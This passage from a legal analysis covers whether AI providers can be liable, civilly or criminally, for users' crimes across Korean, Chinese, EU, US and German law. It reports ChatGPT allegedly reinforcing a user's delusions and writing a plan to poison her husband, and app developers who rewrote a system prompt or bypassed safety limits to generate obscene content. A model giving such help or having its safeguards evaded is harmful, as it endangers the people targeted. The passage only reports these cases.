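The Supreme Court's decision 2008Da53812 went beyond requiring services to respond to complaints. After a woman killed herself, users of four web portals accused her former boyfriend of abandoning her while she was pregnant. He sued the portals for defamation. According to WILMap, Stanford University's database of law on online intermediaries, the court upheld awards of 5 million to 10 million won against Naver, Daum, SK Communications and Yahoo Korea.

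The court held that a portal is liable if the content is clearly illegal, the portal was aware of it, and controlling it was technically and financially possible. A specific request from the victim proves awareness, as does evidence that the portal knew how and why the post appeared. A portal also counts as aware if it clearly could have known about the post, even if nobody complained. It must then remove the post and block similar ones. WILMap objects that this amounts to a duty to monitor, because a portal cannot safely wait for complaints.

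The court applied a stricter rule, quoted by the law firm Daeryun, to articles that a portal had selected itself. A portal that stores other people's articles, selects some and posts them in a space it manages is liable for defamation along with the original author, because selecting an article shows that it recognised the content. A chatbot seems closer to this case, since it also selects what to present. But the court inferred recognition from an editorial choice, and nobody at OpenAI chooses or reads an answer before the user gets it. A Korean court would therefore have to decide whether a company recognises what its model writes.

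Park found no Korean precedent, as of October 2025, that applied the general rules on defamation to AI-generated content.

### Filtering after the Nth Room crimes

In the Nth Room case, which came to light in 2019 and 2020, men blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold access to them in Telegram chat rooms. The National Assembly responded by requiring certain online services to filter uploads, whether or not anyone has complained. Koo's *'Nth Room Prevention Act' Applied to Internet Businesses* reports that the duty covers services where users post and share public information, if they have annual sales of more than 1 billion won (about $700,000) or more than 100,000 daily users. A service that intentionally leaves illegally filmed content online can be fined up to 3% of its sales, according to Koo's *'Nth Room Prevention Act' Fully Enforced... 3% Penalty on Sales Imposed*.

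Asia Economy's *The n번방 Prevention Law* explains that the filter compares each uploaded video with a government database of known illegal footage. It can recognise copies of that footage, but a newly generated video has no match in the database. Asia Economy also reports that the filtering duty did not apply to Telegram, the service at the centre of the scandal.

In October 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld the filtering duty. Open Net Korea's *Regretting the Constitutional Court’s Decision Upholding the “Nth Room Prevention Act”* (2026) argues that screening every video before publication is a form of prior censorship. Supporters reply that the filter blocks only videos that are already illegal.

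A model provider only partly fits these Korean categories. It runs an online service, and if it lets users publish images or custom chatbots, it is much like a portal. But Article 44-2 concerns information meant for the public, and the filtering duty concerns material that users share, so neither fits a private answer that a model wrote for one person.

### China's Civil Code and the provider as content producer

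The Chinese Civil Code has a general notice-and-takedown system. Article 1194 makes both users and online services liable for their own infringements of other people's rights. Article 1195 lets a victim send the service a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The service must forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the material or disabling a link. If it is too slow, it shares liability with the user for the additional harm. Under Article 1196, the user can reply with evidence that the material is lawful, and the service must then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court or to the authorities within a reasonable time.

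Under Article 1197, even without notice, a service is jointly liable for a user's infringement of someone's rights if it knows or should know of the infringement and does not take necessary measures. The "should know" standard lets courts expect more care from a service that promotes or profits from the material.

Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online information content. Elsewhere in Chinese internet regulation, that term means the people and organisations that make or publish content, as distinct from the platforms that carry it. The regulator therefore treats a company whose chatbot writes something illegal like the person who wrote a post. The company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody had complained, and Article 14 separately requires it to deal with illegal content.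 The Measures define "provider" broadly, to include companies that offer a service built on someone else's model.

### Two courts and one superhero

Chinese courts have had to reconcile this with the older rules in two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero.

In the Guangzhou case, the defendant ran a website that generated images from text using another company's model. Tse (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation*, identifies the plaintiff as a Shanghai company with exclusive Chinese rights to the character Ultraman. The plaintiff entered the prompts itself and got pictures of Ultraman, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website directly liable, without first finding that any user had infringed.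 According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court reasoned that the system had generated the images autonomously.

The company's fault still affected the damages. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* reports that the court expected the company to have a complaints channel, warn users about infringement and label its images. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the company to prevent further infringing images while still letting users enter prompts normally. Deleting the existing images would not have been enough, because the model could make new ones.

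The defendant in Hangzhou let users make their own image models. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model and trained a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a model to a particular character or style. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes the resulting models' cover and sample pictures as substantially similar to the original. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) says the platform displayed AI-generated pictures on its homepage under headings such as "Recommendations" and "IP Works", which makes it harder to believe that the company did not know what its users were making.

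The Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement, and an appeal court affirmed the ruling in December 2024. Song and Wang summarise the reasoning in terms close to Article 1197, saying that the platform knew or should have known what users were doing and failed to take effective action. Hogan Lovells reports that the plaintiff asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000.

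The rulings differ mainly because the Guangzhou users supplied only words, while the Hangzhou users supplied the pictures and trained the add-on. Article 9 was in force throughout both cases, yet the Hangzhou courts still asked what the platform knew about its users. Article 9 therefore seems to determine a provider's duties to the regulator but not, by itself, who committed a civil wrong. Neither ruling is a close precedent for violent crime, because both concerned copyright, where the output itself is the infringement, whereas an accurate answer about medicines infringes nobody's rights until someone uses it to hurt a person.

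### What knowledge requires

These rules hardly apply to the Gangbuk killings. Kim's victims could not have complained about chats they never saw, and deleting her remark about having committed many crimes would not have protected anyone. A claim over ChatGPT's answers would probably fall outside the European exemption and fit poorly into the Korean and Chinese takedown rules, so the families would still have to prove OpenAI was at fault.

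| System | What counts as knowledge | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Actual knowledge of specific illegal activity or content, including from a clear notice; for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent | The host quickly removes or blocks the content, or loses its exemption |
| South Korea | A specific request from the victim, concrete awareness of how and why a post appeared, or circumstances showing that the service could have known | The service removes clearly illegal content and blocks similar posts where it can; in doubtful cases it may block access temporarily |
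| China | A notice with preliminary evidence, or circumstances in which the service knew or should have known | The service forwards any notice and takes necessary measures, or shares liability with the user |

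## When a provider becomes a party to the crime

Complicity is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. The getaway driver in a bank robbery, for example, is guilty along with the person who goes in. A company that runs an AI model could in principle be guilty in the same way if its employees knew enough about a user's crime and the company helped anyway. As of early December 2026, no court in South Korea, the European Union, the United States or China appears to have convicted the developer of a general-purpose model on this basis. Chinese courts have imprisoned people who built sexual chatbots on other companies' models, but convicted them of making illegal material themselves.

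### The elements of complicity

The details differ between countries, but a prosecutor generally has to prove that another person committed or attempted a crime, that the accused did something to help or encourage it, and that the accused had a guilty state of mind.

The user's crime is often the easiest element to prove. Kim So-young's murder conviction would establish it if upheld on her appeal. The element is missing when a user asks for a plan and never acts on it, or when the user's conduct is legal. An adult in China who reads an obscene story alone commits no crime, so nobody can be an accomplice.

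Advice counts as help in criminal law, so a chatbot's answer can count. The help need not be indispensable. American courts accept quite minor assistance, and a helper has no complete defence just because the criminal could have found the same information in a library. Identifying what the company did, and when, is harder because its engineers trained the model months earlier and no employee chose the answer. A prosecutor could treat running the service as the act of help, but would then have to prove that the people who ran it had a guilty state of mind. Failing to close a suspicious account is an omission, which normally counts only if some other law required the company to act.

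Countries differ most over the state of mind an accomplice must have. Under American federal law, a helper must intend to make the crime succeed. Under German and Korean law, it is also enough that the helper foresaw that the crime might happen and accepted that possibility. The Seoul court applied this standard, called conditional intent, to Kim. Carelessness generally does not make someone an accomplice.

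### Proving what a company knew

A company has no mind, so courts look at the people who work for it. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. German criminal law punishes only people, so a prosecutor would have to accuse a particular manager or developer. South Korea punishes companies only where a statute provides for it, and China punishes them for a list of offences.

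Prosecutors usually prove knowledge with complaints, internal emails, test reports and records of who opened a file. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if no single teller understood that the bank had to file a report. Courts have been much more reluctant to establish a company's intent by combining the states of mind of different employees. A company also can't protect itself by choosing not to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

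Courts attribute the knowledge of human employees to companies, but none appears to have treated an AI model as an employee for this purpose. If a customer tells a pharmacist about a plan to poison someone, the pharmacy may know about the plan because the pharmacist works there. When the customer types the same thing into a chatbot, the model produces a reply, but the provider's employees may never learn of the plan, even if people say loosely that the model "knew" about it.

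This gives companies an odd advantage, since replacing staff with software reduces what they legally know. If a filter flags a conversation and nobody reads the alert, the company has a record but arguably no knowledge. A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness if managers had arranged for the alerts to go unread, but that argument is much weaker if there were too many to read.

### The Florida State University investigation

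On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that prosecutors had looked through the chats between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting. Ikner was then facing two counts of first-degree murder, and prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty.

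In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The office relies on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may count as a principal, provided someone commits or attempts the crime. A principal faces the same punishment as the person who committed or attempted the crime, although a company can only be fined.

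The announcement does not mention the helper's state of mind. Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed and did or said something meant to help. ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had this intent.

Their subpoenas look like a first step towards that. They asked for OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and for charts of the company's management on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for handling threats and whether they followed the rules. But unless someone at OpenAI had read Ikner's chats, the records are more likely to show that staff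 were careless than that they wanted people to be shot.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. She also said the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative. The availability of the information is a weak defence to the claim that ChatGPT helped, since help need not be indispensable. The lack of encouragement is a stronger defence, because encouragement would have been the most direct evidence of intent, if a court were willing to treat a model's output as evidence of its developer's state of mind.

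The investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), when Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Under such a law, prosecutors might not need to find a guilty employee. The proposal could mean that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law covers OpenAI, though he was also campaigning for the November election. He separately brought a civil suit on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charge against OpenAI appears to have been announced by early December.

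### The Supreme Court on suppliers who look away

Three recent Supreme Court rulings would help OpenAI. All are civil cases, and none binds a Florida court applying Florida criminal law. But two use a test drawn from the law of criminal complicity, and a judge would probably not convict a company on facts too weak for a civil claim.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They said the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the platforms had treated the group like any other user. It left open whether a business might be liable if it provided a routine service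 in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales by supplying dealers who, it said, were known to sell to traffickers for the drug cartels. The court unanimously held that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. Selling to the whole trade while knowing that some dealers break the law looked more like indifference than assistance.

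The latest ruling is *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet access provider that kept serving customers after learning that they were pirating music. The US Supreme Court reversed it, and all nine justices agreed on the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the majority's test, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that inducing means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A general-purpose model has so many lawful uses that it would clearly not count as tailored to infringement.

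The ruling might not extend beyond copyright. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, notes that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no specific rules on contributory infringement, so the court relied on its own precedents. Florida, by contrast, has a statute on aiding crime. Two justices also thought the majority had gone too far. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent, but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026).

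A chatbot is more involved with its users than any of these defendants were, because it composes its own replies. A prosecutor could use this to distinguish the cases on whether the provider helped the crime. But it is much weaker evidence of the provider's intent, because the system generates the replies automatically.

An older case shows what might be enough to make a supplier a conspirator. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold morphine to a small-town doctor for years, in quantities far beyond the needs of any medical practice. The company knew the doctor, could tell from his orders that the drugs were going to illegal use, and kept encouraging him to buy more. The closest equivalent would be an AI company whose staff worked out that a customer was using its model for crime and kept the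 account open for the revenue.

### German law and images of child abuse

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how German law would treat the people behind an image model that a user has used to make child sexual abuse material.

Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user downloads a general-purpose image model and makes illegal images with it. They varied features such as the model's purpose, its terms of use and how its developer published it. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the whole group discussed the disagreements until it resolved them.

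The experts concluded that the user would be the main offender and that the person legally responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding. Aiding requires at least conditional intent, and the strongest evidence for or against it would be the quality of the safeguards. A conviction for aiding is unlikely if the safeguards are state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, but if they are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the developer accepted the risk.

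For a model that users download, the safeguards must be state of the art at the time of download, which may be years after release. For a hosted model, they must meet that standard at every request. The experts therefore advise providers to host their models, even though hosting makes providers more likely to learn about crimes and have to act. If another company modifies a model, responsibility shifts mainly to that company, but the original developer can still be held responsible.

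Terms of use that forbid such images give a developer no protection and can be evidence that it foresaw the danger. Technical expertise can also count against a developer, because an expert can less plausibly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues add that the risk management required by the EU's AI Act should reveal this kind of misuse, which could affect how a court judges intent. A provider that documents a danger and does nothing about it would be in a worse position than one that never considered it, at least in theory.

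These conclusions are predictions by four lawyers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might read the law differently, that the analysis covers only Germany, and that a conviction would require a prosecutor and judges who agreed with their reading. They knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider, though French prosecutors are investigating X over its chatbot Grok. They also cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach child abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

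The findings are also hard to apply to poisoning. A filter can block images of child abuse without hurting honest users because such images are illegal whoever asks for them, whereas an answer about a dangerous dose is usually harmless. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is also more lenient towards everyday business. Someone who provides an ordinary service and merely thinks a customer might misuse it is normally not an accomplice, unless the customer is so obviously intent on crime that providing the service amounts to siding with the customer.

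### Aiding by hyperlink in South Korea

Article 32 of Korea's Criminal Act punishes anyone who aids another person's crime, with a lighter sentence than the main offender's. The Supreme Court applied it to an online service in September 2021, in decision 2017Do19025. The defendant earned advertising money from a website that linked to television programmes and films other people had uploaded to foreign video sites without permission. In 2015 the court had held that posting a link could not be aiding, because a link only shows where something is. A majority now overruled that decision. It held that someone who knows the material is infringing and keeps posting links to it for profit helps the uploader's continuing crime by making the material easier for the public to reach.

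The judges tried to keep ordinary linking legal. The help must make a real contribution to the crime, for instance by making it more likely to succeed. A person who posts a link without clearly recognising that the material is illegal may not be guilty.

An AI provider resembles the linking site in that it operates continuously, makes money, and gives answers that can make a crime easier. But the defendant in the linking case picked each link and knew what it led to, while nobody at OpenAI picks the model's answers. In Kim's case, it would also be doubtful whether the answers contributed to the crime, since she might have found the same warnings on a medicine leaflet.

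An earlier ruling is less favourable to providers. In a 2007 case about the operators of Soribada, a music-sharing service, the Supreme Court held that an aider need not know when or where the main offender acts, or even who that person is. Conditional intent towards the infringement was enough. On this reasoning, a company could be guilty without knowing about any individual user if its product was so commonly used for one type of crime that its managers must have accepted the result. This could matter for the provider of an app that mostly makes fake nude images of real people. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot faces much less risk of being found to have aided a murder, because very few of its users are planning one.

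### Chinese offences for online services

China has two offences that let prosecutors charge an online service without proving ordinary complicity. Both date from 2015 and carry up to three years in prison.

Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law applies to a provider that neglects its legal duties to manage online security and then refuses a regulator's order to correct this. The refusal must have serious results, such as illegal information spreading widely. The order gives the provider clear warning, so prosecutors don't have to show that it knew about any particular user's crime.

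Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law covers anyone who knows that other people are using information networks to commit crimes and gives them technical support, advertising or payment services, if the circumstances are serious. A 2019 interpretation by the country's highest court and prosecution office lists facts from which a court may infer this knowledge, including continuing after a regulator's warning, charging abnormal prices and supplying tools made specially for crime. An AI company that kept serving a known fraud ring could fit this description. It is less clear that a poisoner who asks a chatbot about medicines is using a network to commit the crime.

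Prosecutors used neither article in the best-known Chinese case about an AI developer. The case concerned Alien Chat, a companion app whose users chatted with invented characters. Its developers connected the app to a foreign language model. They rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content. By the time of the arrests in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, and its paying members had spent more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000), according to Yangtse Evening Post's report of 3 December 2026. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them as obscene.

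In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one defendant to four years and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed, and on 3 December 2026 a higher court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left the sentences unchanged. Beijing News' report on the appeal ruling (2026) describes how the authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. For one of the defendants, the police chose production, the prosecutors who brought the case chose dissemination, and the trial judges went back to production.

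The courts therefore convicted the developers of their own offence, not as accomplices of their users. A complicity charge would have been difficult because private chatting is not a crime. Chinese law also ranks joint offenders by role, and the shorter sentence may reflect a smaller role. However, the first news of the appeal ruling came from a relative and a defence lawyer and did not include the court's reasons.

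A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, explained this approach more fully in a case Legal Daily (2026) reported in November. Six people had bypassed a model's safety limits and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 images, many of them obscene. The defendants argued that the users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that the users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

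The defendants in both cases were deployers who had removed safeguards on purpose. The judgments offer little support for prosecuting a company whose safeguards merely failed, and neither court appears to have considered the developer of the underlying model.

### Awareness, knowledge and intent

Every large provider knows that some of its users are criminals. OpenAI, for example, publishes reports about accounts it has banned for fraud and other abuse. If this general awareness were enough to make a provider an accomplice, telephone companies and knife makers would be accomplices too. Most courts have avoided that result, except with products that people use mainly for crime.

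Knowledge of a particular crime is a more realistic basis for prosecution, because providers monitor conversations and sometimes have employees read them. Intent is the hardest to prove against a general-purpose provider, though it can be obvious in a product designed for an illegal purpose.

| What people at the company know or want | United States | Germany and South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
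| They know that some users commit crimes | Almost never enough | Usually not enough, unless they accept a high risk of a particular type of crime | Not enough by itself; refusing a regulator's order can be a separate offence |
| They know about a particular user's crime and keep helping | Strong evidence of intent, but not always enough | Probably enough | Can be enough under Article 287-2 if the user commits the crime through a network |
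| They want the crime to succeed, or build the product for it | Enough | Enough | Enough, and the developer may count as the main offender |

In the Gangbuk case, there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Kim's chats before the men died. If no one did, a Korean prosecutor could show only that OpenAI's staff knew in general that people sometimes ask about overdoses for bad reasons, which would almost certainly not amount to aiding murder. The case would be much closer if an employee had read her December remark about having committed many crimes and her January questions about fatal doses, and had left the account open.

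## Civil liability for careless or defective design

A provider may owe damages to a victim's family even if no prosecutor could convict it, because a civil claim does not require proof that anyone at the company wanted a crime to happen. The two main grounds are negligence, which depends on how the company behaved, and product liability, which depends on whether its product was defective. As of early December 2026, no court in the four systems appears to have ordered the provider of a general-purpose model to compensate the victim of a user's violent crime.

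### Careless conduct and defective products

If a kettle's handle breaks off and someone is scalded, a negligence claim depends on whether the manufacturer designed or tested the kettle carelessly. Under product liability, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took reasonable care, because the kettle was unsafe.

| What the plaintiff must prove | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
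| Duty | The company owed the victim reasonable care, usually because it could foresee the risk | The company made or sold the product |
| Breach or defect | The company did less than a reasonable company would have done | The product was less safe than people may expect, or lacked a necessary warning |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the harm | The defect led to the harm |
| Damage | Death, injury or another loss that the law compensates | Usually death, injury or damage to property |

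The difference is smaller in practice, at least in the United States. Many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

Causation is the hardest element to prove when the user is a criminal. The plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the company's carelessness or the defect, which is difficult if, for example, a poisoner might have found the same facts in a library. The link must also be close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime as a new cause that relieves whoever was careless earlier, but they make an exception if the crime is the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's front door unlocked for months can still be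 liable when a burglar walks in.

In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover damages from a shop that had sold her drunk former boyfriend the rifle he used to shoot her. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies whose video games, film and websites had allegedly influenced a teenager who shot his classmates. It held that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting and that the teenager's deliberate act broke the causal chain.

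A chatbot provider may have the kind of warning that the games companies never had, because its system receives what the customer types. But the provider's employees usually see nothing, whereas the clerk at K-Mart could see the buyer.

### Garcia on duty and on apps as products

The leading American ruling on a chatbot company's civil liability is Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The company also raised a free-speech defence.

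The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, argued that the company owed him a duty because it controlled the app and aimed it at minors. Conway found no authority for this. A hospital must protect a patient from suicide because it has custody of the patient, which an app doesn't have over its users. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided they can control the risk. Garcia alleged that the founders knew the dangers. Google, their former employer, had declined to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway held that releasing the app to the public in these circumstances was enough to create a duty.

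The company also argued that the app was a service and so could not be a defective product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* adds that it argued software is not a tangible good. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, which is why an appeals court rejected a strict liability claim over the game Dungeons & Dragons. However, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit by a man who claimed the app had distracted the Lyft driver who hit him.

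Conway followed the Lyft case. She held that Character Technologies' app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. She reasoned that the conversations may have been what harmed the boy, but that the design defects had made them possible.

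This reasoning could leave little of the distinction, because a plaintiff can redescribe almost any harmful answer as the result of a missing filter. But always excluding claims about words would be too generous to companies. Producing words is nearly all a chatbot does, so hardly any chatbot could count as defective.

Garcia's claim for failure to warn also survived, because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. Such a claim is much weaker when the user is a criminal, because a warning to the user would be useless and the victim may never have opened the app. The victim's lack of any relationship with the company is less of an obstacle, since Florida extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

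Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned that rulings like this might give plaintiffs false hope about how such suits will end (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

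### The suits over the Florida State University shooting

The suits over the 2025 campus shooting rely on the same grounds, but in these cases the user killed other people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. According to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, a survivor, Reese Gourley, brought another federal suit in August. Two more women filed *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* in the Tallahassee court, and their complaints also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

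Joshi's claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, News4JAX reports. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is obviously likely to misuse it, as K-Mart did with the rifle.

Her complaint mainly alleges that any thinking human would have concluded from the gunman's conversations as a whole that he was planning an attack, and that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat (News From The States). Joshi thinks it should have had a guardrail that told someone the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. This argument fits Garcia well because it blames the app's design more than the content of its answers. On causation, the complaint calls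 the product's unsafe condition a substantial factor in the injuries, CyberScoop reports.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan, Law360 reported. This defence is weaker in negligence than against a criminal charge, because a company may be liable in negligence for failing to discover what reasonable care would have revealed. Having only software process the conversations does not help OpenAI's defence if a reasonable company would have had the software flag them.

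OpenAI's argument is stronger on causation. Under Florida law, a general risk of harm is enough to create a duty, but causation requires that the defendant could have foreseen roughly what happened. OpenAI can argue that millions of people ask about guns and campuses, and almost none of them attack anyone. Joshi can answer that the whole series of questions was far more unusual than any one of them. She would still have to show that an alert would have reached the police in time and that they would have acted on it.

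OpenAI's objection to the criminal investigation, that the information was widely available, also applies to her claims about the answers themselves. OpenAI also said then that it works continuously to strengthen safeguards that "detect harmful intent", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. That work is evidence that OpenAI took care, but also that it foresaw that some users would intend harm.

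Similar evidence has helped OpenAI before. In the radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit, a Georgia court found that the company's extensive efforts to reduce false answers showed it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). A jury in a shooting case might demand more, since the harm is much worse than a false statement that nobody believed. No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss appears to have been published by early December.

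### The North Carolina murder-plot suit

James Gates, a North Carolina man, filed the suit closest to the Gangbuk case. He says his estranged wife poisoned him in 2025 with ChatGPT's help. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he is suing OpenAI and Altman on nine grounds. It dates the filing to early November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) lists it among suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October.

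Gates alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

If Gates can prove this, his case on causation is stronger than one based on accurate answers about medicines. A leaflet lists dangerous doses, but it doesn't encourage a reader's belief that her husband is her enemy or adapt a plan to her household. OpenAI could no longer argue that she would have found the same material in a library, although it could argue that she would have tried to kill him anyway. The allegations are also relevant to breach, because a company can train a model to refuse an open request for a murder plan and still give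 patients safety information.

### Suits by state attorneys general

At least ten states have sued OpenAI. They rely largely on consumer-protection law, which lets a state act against a company that misleads its customers.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

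On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, particularly to parents, when they were not. Their examples of harm include ChatGPT assisting with violence or failing to discourage it. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

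Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court. In its announcement, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, and mentions violence by children against others (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Oregon also wants the court to make OpenAI adopt stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

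A state that sues a company for deception can generally win by proving that the company misled the public, without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death. But such a claim depends on what the company promised, so a provider that never advertised its chatbot as safe would be harder to sue for deception, even if its safeguards were worse. Penalties also go to the state, although some laws let it seek compensation for residents.

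### How many cases are pending

By 4 September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). That count included 30 new suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It predates the suits by the eight states and Oregon, and four private injury suits filed in San Francisco in October. California has combined many of the cases filed there into one coordinated proceeding. Most of the suits unconnected to shootings concern users who harmed themselves or became delusional, so the total is a poor measure of how often chatbots help people commit crimes.

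Courts have decided very little despite the many cases. In Garcia, a trial court ruled that a chatbot company can owe its users a duty of care and that an app's design can be a defective product. In Walters, another trial court ruled that serious precautions can defeat a negligence claim over false statements. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a provider owes a duty to someone whom a user attacks, or on whether a user's violent crime breaks the chain of causation between a chatbot's answers and the victim's injuries. The Florida federal court could be the first to address both questions if it rules on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

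### The EU's new product liability directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers in the EU liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Member states must also write the directive's rules into national law by that date. If a country is late, a victim there cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. The country's courts would have to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

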